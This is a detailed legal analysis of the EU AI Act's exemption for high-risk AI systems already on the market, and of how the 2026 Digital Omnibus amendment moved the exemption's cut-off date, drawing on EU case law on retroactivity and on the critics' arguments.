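# Non-retroactivity of the EU AI Act and the high-risk systems exempted by the 2026 delay

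## The AI Act, high-risk systems and the argument about the delay

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). As a regulation, it directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state.

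The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, start last. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (the 2026 amendment). A system that is already on the market when the high-risk rules start does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. Critics of the postponement concluded that many sensitive systems could stay outside the Act permanently.

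The Act's scope article, archived in its original form in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), covers any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. It excludes systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and systems that serve only scientific research.

### Risk tiers and the two routes to high-risk status

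The Act sets duties according to risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The second level is high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use only under strict duties. The third is systems with transparency duties. A chatbot, for example, has to make clear that the user is not talking to a person. All other systems carry no duties. An estimate from the time of the proposal put 85% of AI systems in this last group, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The bans apply to every system regardless of when it came onto the market, so the dispute about older systems does not affect the bans.

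A system can become high-risk in two ways, and each has its own annex to the Act and its own start date.

The first route is through product safety law. *Article 6*, reproduced in its amended form on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets two conditions, and a system must meet both. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or must itself be such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. Annex I covers medical devices, toys and radio equipment, among other products. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for some Annex I sectors to their own laws. These sectors include aviation and, since the 2026 amendment, machinery. Systems that are high-risk by this route are called Annex I systems.

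The other route depends on use alone. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Within each area, the annex names particular purposes. Systems that are high-risk for this reason are called Annex III systems, and hiring software is the standard example. The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a tool that reads CVs, compares them with job descriptions or past hiring data, and gives recruiters scores or a list of the top five candidates. Recruiters can overrule the tool, but the Commission still classes it as high-risk because its ranking is a primary input to the decision and could disadvantage groups such as women or candidates with disabilities.

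A system used in a sensitive area is not automatically high-risk. A tool that only schedules interviews is not high-risk because it performs what the Act calls a narrow procedural task, and a system that only does preparatory work for a human assessment may also fall outside the label. A tool that helps applicants polish their own CVs is outside the hiring category because the employer never sees its output. But an Annex III system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data to evaluate them, is always high-risk.

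### Who has to do what

Most of the duties fall on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, describes a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds a ranking tool for its own recruitment is both. The Act uses "operator" to cover providers, deployers and others in the supply chain, such as importers and distributors.

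Before a high-risk system reaches the market, its provider must set up a process for managing risks, control data quality, write technical documentation, and design the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. The system must be accurate, robust and secure. The provider also needs a quality management system and must put the AI system through a conformity assessment, the check that it meets these requirements, as AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* sets out. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and give deployers instructions. Deployers that are public authorities, or that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price insurance, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of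 June 13, 2024*. According to the 2026 amendment, the risks lawmakers had in mind include bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency.

### The old dates and the new ones

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the original timetable, in which the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. The rules for Annex III systems would have started then, and those for Annex I systems a year later. The 2026 amendment moved both dates, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

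| | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems (high-risk by use) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Annex I systems (high-risk as or in regulated products) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

As of December 2026, the delay allows a company to launch a CV-ranking tool in the EU without a conformity assessment under the Act. The dispute is about what happens to that tool after December 2027.

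### The Tech Policy Press article

On 2 April 2026 the online publication Tech Policy Press ran *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* by Joana Soares, a freelance journalist in Brussels. Soares (2026) argued that the planned delay could leave some of the most sensitive uses of AI permanently outside the Act, because Article 111 makes the rules non-retroactive by exempting systems already on the market.

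Soares wrote her article before the amendment was final. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had each adopted a position but had not yet agreed on a common text, and the amendment entered into force only on 27 July. The postponed start dates in her article match those in the final law. She also wrote that systems intended for public authorities would have to comply from 31 December 2030, but the adopted text sets 2 August 2030.

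Three people in the article carry the argument, and they do not all make the same claim.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" and "a weak spot". His main concern was that the timetable gives companies an incentive to launch before the rules start. He argued that this incentive is strongest for the riskiest systems, because they would otherwise face the most obligations.

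Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave the example of hiring software. She said a system placed on the market before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless someone substantially alters it after that date. Her claim is about what the law permits for one system, so it would hold even if only one company ever used the exemption.

Bram Vranken, a researcher and campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks corporate lobbying in Brussels, went further. He said that a large share of the high-risk systems that reach the market before December 2027 "will never have to comply with the rules". He shared Lagodinsky's concern about a rush to market and added that companies have a motive to launch early because doing so saves them the cost of compliance. Vranken's claim is a forecast of how many systems will stay exempt, so it needs more support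 than Caroli's. Neither he nor Lagodinsky gave a figure.

### The argument in five premises

A few terms make the argument easier to state. The cut-off date is the date before which a system must have been placed on the market or put into service to be exempt. Placing on the market means making the system available in the EU for the first time; putting into service means supplying it for first use to a deployer, or for the provider's own use. A high-risk AI system that makes the cut-off is a legacy system, and the rule that spares it is the legacy exemption. With these terms, the critics' case comes to this:

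1. Existing systems are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly.
2. The delay moves the cut-off date later.
3. For private-sector systems the exemption never expires.
4. Many high-risk systems will be launched before the cut-off date and will stay unchanged.
5. Other law does not give equivalent oversight.

Conclusion: a significant part of the market for high-risk AI stays permanently outside the Act's oversight.

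Soares stated the first three premises in roughly this form. Premise 3 covers only the private sector because systems intended for public authorities must comply by a set date even if nothing about them has changed. Premises 1 and 3 are enough to support Caroli's claim about the hiring tool.

The conclusion about the market also needs premise 4, which joins a prediction about when companies will launch their products with a separate one about how they will treat them afterwards. A company could easily launch in 2027, as the first predicts, and then redesign its product in 2029, contrary to the second. It is also unclear what the "significant part" is a part of. Vranken spoke of a share of the systems launched before December 2027, while Soares ended her article with the possibility that a significant part of the market would be out of reach by the time the strictest rules apply. The two shares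 can differ, because most legacy systems might stay exempt while newer products shrink their share of the market year by year.

Soares's article leaves premise 5 mostly implicit. A system outside the AI Act can still be subject to other laws, so it is outside oversight only if those laws leave a gap. The article's closest thing to a defence of the premise comes from a related debate over whether products such as toys and medical devices should be regulated under their own sector's law instead of the AI Act. Lagodinsky objected that existing product laws contain no safeguards specific to AI. Caroli imagined a chatbot inside a doll that tells a child to do something harmful, and said that nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until lawmakers had updated the toy rules. More generally, the Commission says in its overview of the Act that existing legislation gives some protection, but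 not enough for the particular problems AI raises, for instance when a rejected applicant cannot find out why a system marked her down.

The exemption predates the delay, and the argument does not claim otherwise. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the old and new wording together, and the exemption is in both. The cut-off date in the 2024 text was 2 August 2026, so a CV-ranking tool launched in July 2026 would have been a legacy system even without the delay.

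The delay widens the exemption to include systems that would otherwise have reached the market too late to qualify. If a company first sells its ranking tool to European employers in March 2027, it no longer needs the conformity assessment that the original timetable would have required before that sale. The legacy exemption continues to cover the tool after 2 December 2027 if its design stays the same. For Annex III systems, the delay exempts sixteen more months of launches than the 2024 Act originally did.

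## Non-retroactivity and the exemption for systems already on the market

The critics' first premise is correct. Article 111(2) exempts existing systems from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. However, Soares's reason for the exemption, that the rules are "not retroactive", is misleading. EU law has a principle against retroactive rules, but it would not have stopped lawmakers from requiring existing systems to comply from a future date, as they have done in other laws and in parts of the AI Act itself.

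### Retroactive and immediate application

A rule is retroactive when it attaches legal consequences to something that ended before the rule existed. Suppose a law passed in 2027 fined companies for having sold hiring software in 2025 without a conformity assessment. By then, the companies could do nothing to avoid the fine. Now suppose the law instead required the same companies to have their software assessed by 2029 or stop supplying it. The software would still date from 2025, but the law would govern what the companies do in 2029, which EU lawyers call immediate application.

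In *Andersson and Wakeras-Andersson v Svenska Staten* (1999), an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice on how to decide a case, distinguished retroactive effect from immediate effect. A rule has retroactive effect if it applies to situations that were "permanently fixed" before it came into force, and immediate effect if it applies to situations that are still continuing.

The European Court of Justice is strict about retroactive rules. In *Racke v Hauptzollamt Mainz* (1979), it held that, as a fundamental principle, a measure cannot apply to people before they have had the chance to learn of it. In *Joined cases C-260/91 and C-261/91* (1993), it said a measure may take effect before its publication only if its purpose demands this and the law duly protects the legitimate expectations of those affected. The Court found the backdating of a charge on milk powder from Spain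 unlawful in that case because the Commission had given no specific reasons for it.

A tobacco case summarised by the legal database Lexploria shows why the Court is strict. Two EU regulations capped the guaranteed quantity of one tobacco variety for the 1988 harvest to curb production. The first appeared after growers had decided what to produce that year, and the second after they had carried out those decisions. The Court held the caps invalid because they came too late to discourage growers from planting the crop.

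Immediate application, by contrast, is the normal case. *Commission v Moravia Gas Storage* (2015) states the general rule that a new provision does not affect situations that have become definitive under the old law, but does govern their future effects, unless special provisions on timing require otherwise. *Land Nordrhein-Westfalen v Pokrzeptowicz-Meyer* (2002) likewise holds that applying a new rule to the rest of a fixed-term employment contract is not retroactive, even though the parties signed the contract under the old law.

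Article 111(2) is a special provision on timing in this sense. Without it, at least some of the high-risk duties would have applied to existing systems as soon as the rules took effect. An employer that uses an old tool to rank applicants in 2028 is acting after that date, as is a provider that runs the tool for customers on its own servers. It is less clear whether the duty to complete a conformity assessment before marketing would have applied, because older systems have already been marketed. To settle the matter, lawmakers would have had to set a date by which providers must bring existing systems into compliance, as Article 111 does for systems intended for public authorities.

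### What companies may expect of the law

A company could still object that it invested under the old rules, and two principles give it some protection. Legal certainty requires rules to be clear, precise and predictable, especially when they impose burdens. The principle of legitimate expectations protects a trader if an EU institution has given it good reason to expect a certain treatment.

Neither amounts to a right to unchanged law, as the European Court of Justice made clear in *Vereniging voor Energie, Milieu en Water and Others* (2005). In 1989 and 1990 SEP, a Dutch company with the exclusive right to import electricity for public distribution, signed three long-term import contracts, the longest of which ran until 2009. In 1996 the EU adopted a directive that opened electricity markets to competition. The Dutch regulator nevertheless reserved 1,500 of the 3,200 megawatts of cross-border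 capacity for SEP in 2000 so that SEP could honour the contracts, and other market participants sued.

SEP's successor argued that both principles entitled it to carry out contracts signed under the earlier law. The Court disagreed. No EU institution had promised that the import monopoly would last, and the EU had made it known that it would liberalise the market in stages. A "prudent and circumspect" trader who can foresee a change cannot invoke legitimate expectations against it. Legal certainty requires lawmakers only to take account of traders' particular situations and, where appropriate, adapt how the new rules apply. The directive met this requirement by letting member states request temporary exemptions, but the Netherlands had not requested one in time.

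The change was much harsher in the European Court of Justice's *Berlington Hungary and Others* (2015). A 2012 Hungarian law banned slot machines outside casinos and cancelled the licences of amusement arcades the day after it entered into force, with no transitional period or compensation. The Court held that a legislature that revokes business licences must give the holders either enough time to adapt or reasonable compensation. It did not require a permanent exemption, even for businesses that lost their licences this abruptly, and it left the national court to decide whether the Hungarian law met the standard.

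An order requiring existing AI systems to comply by, say, 2030 would be milder, because it would set conditions for a business instead of ending it and would give companies years to prepare. It could still come close to a ban for some providers. A provider that kept poor records of its training data, for example, might have to rebuild its model or withdraw it. Under the reasoning in *Berlington*, that provider would have a good claim to a long transition, or perhaps to compensation.

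Companies have also had plenty of warning, because the final list of duties has been public since July 2024. A company that launches a CV-ranking tool in March 2027 can hardly claim that the rules surprised it. The systems that the delay adds to the exemption therefore have the weakest claim to it on grounds of legitimate expectations. The one good counterargument is that the technical standards were late, so providers knew which duties were coming but not exactly how to fulfil them. That justifies giving providers more time, but it does not explain why their systems should never have to comply.

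Now that the exemption is law, companies may come to rely on it and would presumably object if a later legislature repealed it. *Plantanol*, a 2009 judgment on biofuel taxes, suggests that this objection would have limited force. The Court held that a member state may in principle withdraw a tax exemption before its announced end date, even without exceptional circumstances. But the Court also recognised in *Berlington* that a sudden withdrawal can seriously harm a trader who has made costly investments to comply with the earlier scheme. Lawmakers could probably repeal the exemption if they gave enough notice.

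### The GDPR's transition rule

Unlike the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gave no lasting exemption to activities already under way. GDPR.eu's *Recital 171 Repeal of Directive 95/46/EC and transitional provisions* reproduces the requirement that organisations bring existing data processing into line within two years of the GDPR's entry into force. A retailer that had kept a customer database since 2005, for example, had to make it comply.

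Under the GDPR, organisations did not have to ask people for consent again if the way they had first obtained it already met the new conditions. A similar rule for AI could have set a compliance date for existing hiring tools and let providers reuse any earlier tests and documentation that met the Act's requirements.

The comparison has limits. The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive, so organisations already had data protection duties and many only had to adjust their practices, whereas the high-risk duties are new to many AI providers. The GDPR also governs the processing of personal data, which is an ongoing activity, while most of the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to a product when it reaches the market.

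### The case for exempting existing systems

The best argument for Article 111(2) rests on that difference. EU product law normally judges a product by the rules in force when its maker placed it on the market. If the EU tightens its toy safety rules in 2028, a doll sold in 2026 does not become illegal, and its maker does not have to recall it just because it would fail the new test. The AI Act takes its basic structure from this body of law, including conformity assessment and the concept of placing on the market. An exemption for existing systems is ordinary in such a law, and "loophole" is a loaded word for it. *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, a guide for companies by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, uses the more neutral term "grandfathering", which means letting existing things continue under the old rules.

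However, software does not fit this model perfectly. A doll leaves the factory and eventually wears out, but a provider may run a hiring tool on its own servers for years and charge for it every month. Product law treats that transaction as finished, although it continues in practice.

The lawmakers gave their reasons in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 177*, cites legal certainty, an appropriate period for operators to adapt, and avoiding market disruption, including by ensuring that people can keep using existing systems.

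Legal certainty is a weak reason for an open-ended exemption, because a fixed compliance date would be at least as certain. Under Article 111(2), a company has to judge after every update whether it has significantly changed the system's design, and SRD Rechtsanwälte warn that the law has not fully settled what counts as a significant change. The need for time to adapt justifies a transition period, but transition periods normally end. Recital 39 of the 2026 amendment describes the exemption as a "grace period", although it has no end date for private-sector systems.

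Continuity of use is a stronger reason for the exemption. A bank may depend on a credit-scoring system whose provider has gone out of business. If nobody is left who can write the technical documentation or put the system through a conformity assessment, a hard deadline would force the bank to switch off a system that works. This supports a lasting exemption for customers who already depend on a system, but it is a much weaker reason to exempt a provider that is still in business and looking for new customers.

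### Article 111(2) clause by clause

The provision, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, has two sentences. The first contains the exemption.

It opens by preserving the bans in Article 5, which bind old and new systems alike.

The exemption is from "this Regulation", not only from the chapter on high-risk systems. Read literally, it could also release a legacy system from some of the Act's other duties, although the dispute is about the high-risk rules.

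The exemption covers "operators" of high-risk AI systems, a term that includes deployers. An employer that uses a legacy CV-ranking tool is therefore exempt from the deployer's duties, just as the software company is exempt from the provider's. The product-law argument does not explain this part of the exemption. An employer that screens applicants in 2028 is making new decisions about new people, even if the tool was sold in 2026, so a duty to supervise the tool during that screening would not be retroactive. The most likely justification is again continuity of use, because an employer may be unable to fulfil some of its duties if the provider does not have to supply the instructions and logging functions they depend on.

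The provision excludes components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems, which have a separate deadline under the article's first paragraph.

All other high-risk systems are exempt if they were placed on the market or put into service before the cut-off date, which the amended text ties to the start of the high-risk rules.

The Act applies to such a system "only if, as from that date", its design changes significantly, so earlier changes do not count. A provider could rebuild its hiring tool in November 2027, release the new version before the rules start on 2 December, and stay exempt as long as it did not significantly change the design afterwards. Recital 177 treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines.

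The second sentence, which begins with "In any case", sets the 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities. According to the recital, lawmakers made this exception "in light of public accountability". They evidently saw no legal obstacle to imposing new duties on existing systems, and they gave a political reason for doing so in the public sector.

### From Article 83 to Article 111

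The exemption dates from the Commission's original proposal of April 2021. Article 83 of that proposal exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before the Act applied, unless their design or intended purpose later changed significantly. It set no deadline for unchanged systems to comply, even those used by public authorities.

The bodies that oversee the GDPR criticized the exemption within two months. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) devoted a separate section to the problem. To close any gaps in protection, the two bodies wanted systems already in operation to meet all the requirements after "a certain implementation phase", much as the GDPR had required. The draft already gave companies 24 months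 between entry into force and application, and the regulators did not consider it appropriate to exempt existing systems for even longer.

The EDPB and EDPS also objected to the test for ending the exemption. The threshold for a "significant" change was unclear, and another passage of the draft set a lower one, requiring a new assessment after any change that might affect a system's compliance. They suggested a similar threshold for Article 83. They also argued that a system can become more dangerous without a change in design, for example because attackers find new ways to manipulate it. They proposed that such outside developments, including well-founded consumer complaints, should also count as grounds for ending the exemption.

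The Council kept the Commission's test in its negotiating position of December 2022. The Parliament's position of June 2023 used "substantial modification" instead and added a duty to bring systems intended for public authorities into compliance. Neither institution proposed a general deadline for the private sector. In October 2023, during negotiations on the final text, the EDPS warned in a further opinion of its own that the exemption would leave some high-risk systems permanently outside the Act, and recommended deleting the exemption. An EU supervisory body had therefore reached the critics' conclusion before the delay, and before campaigners and politicians took it up in 2026.

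The 2024 text, now numbered Article 111, drew on both positions. It kept the Commission's "significant changes", and recital 177 linked the phrase to the Parliament's preferred term. It dropped "intended purpose" from the article but left it in the recital. It also included the deadline for public authorities, which gave the data protection bodies part of what they had asked for, but it left out their proposal on outside risks. If attackers learn in 2029 how to manipulate a legacy credit-scoring system used by private banks, the system remains exempt as long as its design does not change significantly.

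## The cut-off date and how the 2026 amendment moved it

The critics' second premise, that the delay moves the cut-off date later, is also correct. Lawmakers moved the date by rewriting Article 111(2), but they could have postponed the high-risk duties and left the old cut-off in place.

### The old and new wording

The 2024 text of Article 111(2) set one cut-off date for every high-risk system, exempting those placed on the market or put into service "before 2 August 2026". In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council replaced that date with "before the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113". Chapter III contains the high-risk rules and Article 113 is the Act's timetable, so the cut-off now depends on when the rules start. If lawmakers postpone the rules again, the cut-off will automatically move later and the exemption will cover more systems.

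Under the 2024 text, the cut-off and the start of the duties fell on the same day for Annex III systems, so a hiring tool was either exempt or had to comply from its launch. For Annex I systems, the duties began a year after the cut-off. An AI-based medical device first sold in October 2026 would have been too late for the exemption, but the high-risk duties would not have applied to it until August 2027.

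Lawmakers could have treated the postponed Annex III systems in the same way. If they had moved the duties to December 2027 but left the cut-off at 2 August 2026, a company could still have launched a CV-ranking tool in March 2027 without a conformity assessment. The tool would have come under the Act that December.

### How the amendment became law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, presented on 19 November 2025, made the start of the high-risk rules depend on a further Commission decision confirming that companies had adequate support for compliance, such as technical standards and guidelines. The rules would start six months after that decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. If the decision came too late or not at all, the rules would still start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems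 and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

The proposal already linked the cut-off to the start of Chapter III, so the cut-off would also have been uncertain. If the Commission had declared the standards ready in January 2027, the exemption for new Annex III systems would have closed in July 2027. A company planning an autumn launch would have had only six months' notice of the cut-off.

Parliament and the Council adopted their positions in March 2026. They had broadly agreed on the new dates before their joint negotiations began, according to *EU AI Omnibus deal reached*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK. The talks still failed on 28 April, and the treatment of AI in machinery became the main dispute of the final negotiations. The institutions announced a deal on 7 May. It replaced the Commission's conditional mechanism with fixed dates, according to *EU AI Act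 Omnibus Agreement* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Gibson Dunn.

Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were originally due to start.

The fixed dates are the fallback dates from the Commission's proposal. They give companies more certainty, but they put the cut-off at the latest point the proposal would have allowed.

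### Late standards and late authorities

Recital 40 of the amendment gives two main reasons for the delay: technical standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date would have put the application of the rules at risk and significantly raised the cost of compliance.

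The standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. For example, it requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust, but a provider needs to know what to measure and how to document it. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing harmonised standards to specify these details. A provider can demonstrate compliance by following them instead of proving separately that its system meets each requirement.

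The national authorities authorise the outside bodies that carry out some conformity assessments. Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of such bodies, said in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Until they named them, she said, the assessment bodies could not get official status and the system could not fully function.

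In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli considered the missing authorities a bigger problem than the missing standards. Standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways, so the Act could legally apply without them, but it needs an enforcement structure in the member states.

The shortage of assessment bodies does not affect all systems equally, though. According to recital 43 of the amendment, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems for which these bodies currently need a designation. Providers of hiring or credit-scoring software assess their own products. The shortage is therefore a good reason to delay the rules for medical devices and facial recognition, but a poor reason to delay them for hiring tools, which are at the centre of the critics' argument. The main reasons to delay the rules for hiring tools are the late standards and the lack of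 supervisors.

The standards were still unfinished after the amendment became law. In late July 2026, an alert from the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), described many of the standards, guidelines and assessment procedures as still in development. On 1 September, Vera Lúcia Raposo wrote in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, that CEN and CENELEC were still working on the standards. She added that a single set of standards for fields as different as healthcare, policing and education may be of little use in some of them.

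Under the amendment, the Commission must have support measures ready "in due time", but the start dates no longer depend on them. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to explain how companies should combine the Act with product safety laws. It has until 2 September 2027, only three months before the Annex III rules start, to publish guidance on monitoring systems after their release. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to apply the rules without them or postpone the rules a second time, which would also extend the exemption.

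This explains why lawmakers postponed the duties, but not why they moved the cut-off. The Commission's explanatory notes present the change to Article 111 only as a result of the proposal's other changes, and recital 39 of the final text refers to giving providers "sufficient time" and clarifying the rules.

The change has a reasonable defence. Under the 2024 text, private companies never had to rework an unchanged Annex III system that was already on the market. If the cut-off had stayed in August 2026, every company that launched such a system during the delay would have had to rework it. Linking the two dates preserved the original arrangement for Annex III systems. The drawback is that an unchanged system launched during the delay never has to meet the requirements, even after the standards are finished.

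### Objections to the delay

Nine civil society organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, urged members of Parliament to reject the amendment. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, coordinated their joint paper, *The AI Omnibus* (2026). The organisations argued that the EU should have dealt with late standards and guidance by providing better support and properly funding the authorities. In their view, reopening a law before it applies gives companies a second chance to weaken obligations they dislike. They also described intense pressure from industry and the German government, particularly over industrial AI.

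On the cut-off, EDRi and its partners made the same point as Lagodinsky and Vranken: the delay gives providers an incentive to launch early.

They criticised the process more sharply. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a summary by one of the nine organisations, objected to weak evidence, too little public-interest consultation and the lack of a proper impact assessment. The Commission had argued in the proposal that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options an impact assessment could meaningfully compare. It published a staff working document instead.

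The European Commission's defence is unconvincing for Article 111(2). The obvious alternative was to postpone the duties but keep the cut-off, which would lead to a very different result for a system launched in 2027. The Commission also said that the amendments did not affect which AI systems the Act regulates, so it expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights. But a later cut-off takes systems out of the Act that the 2024 text would have covered.

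The complaint about consultation is weaker. The Commission received 513 responses to a call for evidence in autumn 2025 and also consulted small businesses and member states. However, that call covered the whole package of digital reforms, and the AI delay was only one part of it.

Caroli pointed out that the Commission could have amended only Article 113 in a separate "quick fix", which might have passed within a couple of months. She was discussing speed, but this narrower amendment would also have postponed the duties without extending the exemption, because the old cut-off was a fixed date in Article 111.

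In July, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported that industry considered the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

Raposo's complaint is nearly the opposite of EDRi's. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment postponed these problems without fixing them. Standards are still unfinished and assessment bodies scarce, so a provider that could not comply because a standard was missing may still lack it at the new deadline. In her view, this uncertainty favours companies with the most lawyers, money and time. But she and EDRi agree that more time alone will not make the law clearer.

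But under the amendment, a provider that launches before the cut-off and keeps its design unchanged may never need the missing standard. Companies that launch later or need to redesign their products still face the uncertainty.

### The claim that the cut-off stayed in August 2026

After the May deal, but before the final wording was widely known, some commentators thought the cut-off might not have moved. Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* listed this question among the points that only the legislative text would clarify.

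Tech Jacks Solutions, a website for compliance professionals, went further in late May. Its article *The EU AI Act Window That Falls Through the Cracks* (2026) warned that the deal had postponed the duties without expressly extending the exemption. On this reading, which the article described as unconfirmed, a system launched between August 2026 and December 2027 would not be exempt. The article advised companies to launch before 2 August 2026 if they could.

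It attributed this reading to Gibson Dunn and a publication called The Lens. But Gibson Dunn's alert of 27 May does not discuss the cut-off for high-risk systems. It describes a separate grace period for marking AI-generated content, which does depend on whether a system was on the market before 2 August 2026. The claim may have come from confusing the two rules.

The claim in its simple form is wrong because the final text of Article 111(2) no longer contains the fixed date. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed removing it, so the cut-off could have stayed only if the negotiators had put it back. Even then, the warning that companies would face full obligations as soon as they launched would have been wrong, because those obligations would not have started until December 2027.

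### Which start date of Chapter III counts

The new wording creates a problem because it refers to "the date" on which Chapter III applies, but the chapter has no single start date. The amendment changed the dates only for the chapter's first three sections. The other two keep the dates in the original Article 113.

| Part of Chapter III | Subject | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4 | National authorities and assessment bodies | 2 August 2025 |
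| Section 5 | Standards, conformity assessment procedures and registration | 2 August 2026 |
| Sections 1–3, except one provision on Commission guidelines | Classification, requirements and duties | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |

The first date makes no sense as a cut-off. It would remove the original Act's exemption for systems launched between August 2025 and August 2026, although the amendment was meant to give providers more time.

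The case for 2 August 2026 is better. Section 5 contains the conformity assessment procedures, which are central to the high-risk rules. Recital 177 of the original Act also ties the exemption to the Act's "general date of application", which is still 2 August 2026. A lawyer could use these points to make the claim from May again.

The argument would still be weak, because it implies that lawmakers replaced the words "2 August 2026" with a more complicated way of saying the same thing. Section 5 also has little effect before Section 1 applies, because Section 1 determines which systems are high-risk. Recital 39 of the amendment describes the exempt systems as those on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply. For a hiring tool, that phrase most naturally means the classification rules and duties that start in December 2027.

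That leaves the two later dates. If 2 August 2028 were the cut-off for every system, a hiring tool launched in January 2028 would be exempt even though the rules for hiring tools had started the month before. The December 2027 start date would then have almost no effect on new products.

A single cut-off of 2 December 2027 is more plausible. It fits the singular "the date", and it is the only cut-off that EDRi and its partners mention. An AI-based medical device launched in January 2028 would then have to meet the high-risk duties, but only from August of that year. The original Act treated Annex I systems in much the same way, so this result would not be absurd.

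But the most natural reading is that each system's cut-off is the start date for its own class. Article 113 sets separate dates for the two classes, and on 2 December 2027 the main duties in Chapter III will not yet apply to a medical device. The phrase "the relevant provisions" also supports this reading. Still, the wording of Article 111(2) does not completely settle the question, and only the European Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

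Some systems belong to both classes. Software that decides which emergency patients need treatment first can be high-risk under Annex III because of its use, and under Annex I because it is also a medical device. The Commission's proposal specified which assessment procedure providers of such systems should follow, but Article 111(2) has no equivalent rule for the cut-off. A company that launches the software in January 2028 could argue that the Annex I date applies and the software is exempt. The software is probably not exempt, because the Annex III duties already applied at launch.

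### Launch dates under the old and new texts

The table below uses the natural reading, which gives each class its own cut-off. It covers systems that are not intended for public authorities and whose design does not change significantly after the cut-off. The Annex I columns apply to products such as medical devices, but not to machinery.

| First launch | Annex III, 2024 text | Annex III, amended text | Annex I, 2024 text | Annex I, amended text |
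|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| October 2026 | Rules apply from launch | Exempt | Rules apply from August 2027 | Exempt |
| January 2028 | Rules apply from launch | Rules apply from launch | Rules apply from launch | Exempt |
| September 2028 | Rules apply from launch | Rules apply from launch | Rules apply from launch | Rules apply from launch |

For Annex III systems, the cut-off and the duties both moved by 16 months. (EDRi gives the delay as 15 months and Raposo as 17, but the two dates are 16 months apart.) For Annex I systems, the duties moved by 12 months, while the cut-off moved by 24 months, from August 2026 to August 2028.

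The difference arises because the original Act set the cut-off a year before the Annex I duties began. Linking the two dates would have added that year to the exemption even without a postponement, and the postponement added another year. If the rival reading is right and December 2027 is the cut-off for all systems, the Annex I cut-off moved by 16 months instead.

The 2024 text set a single cut-off date for all high-risk systems. Recital 177 suggests that this was deliberate, since it also refers to one general date. Tech Jacks Solutions mistakenly assumed that the original cut-off for Annex I systems was August 2027, which would mean the amendment moved it by only 12 months. The mistake is understandable, because the duties for those systems were originally due to start then.

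Caroli, Vranken and EDRi all concentrate on December 2027, the date for hiring software and other Annex III systems. They therefore understate how strong the second premise is for AI in regulated products. A company that first sells an AI-based medical device in July 2028 can rely on the exemption, although under the original Act the high-risk rules would by then have applied to such devices for almost a year.

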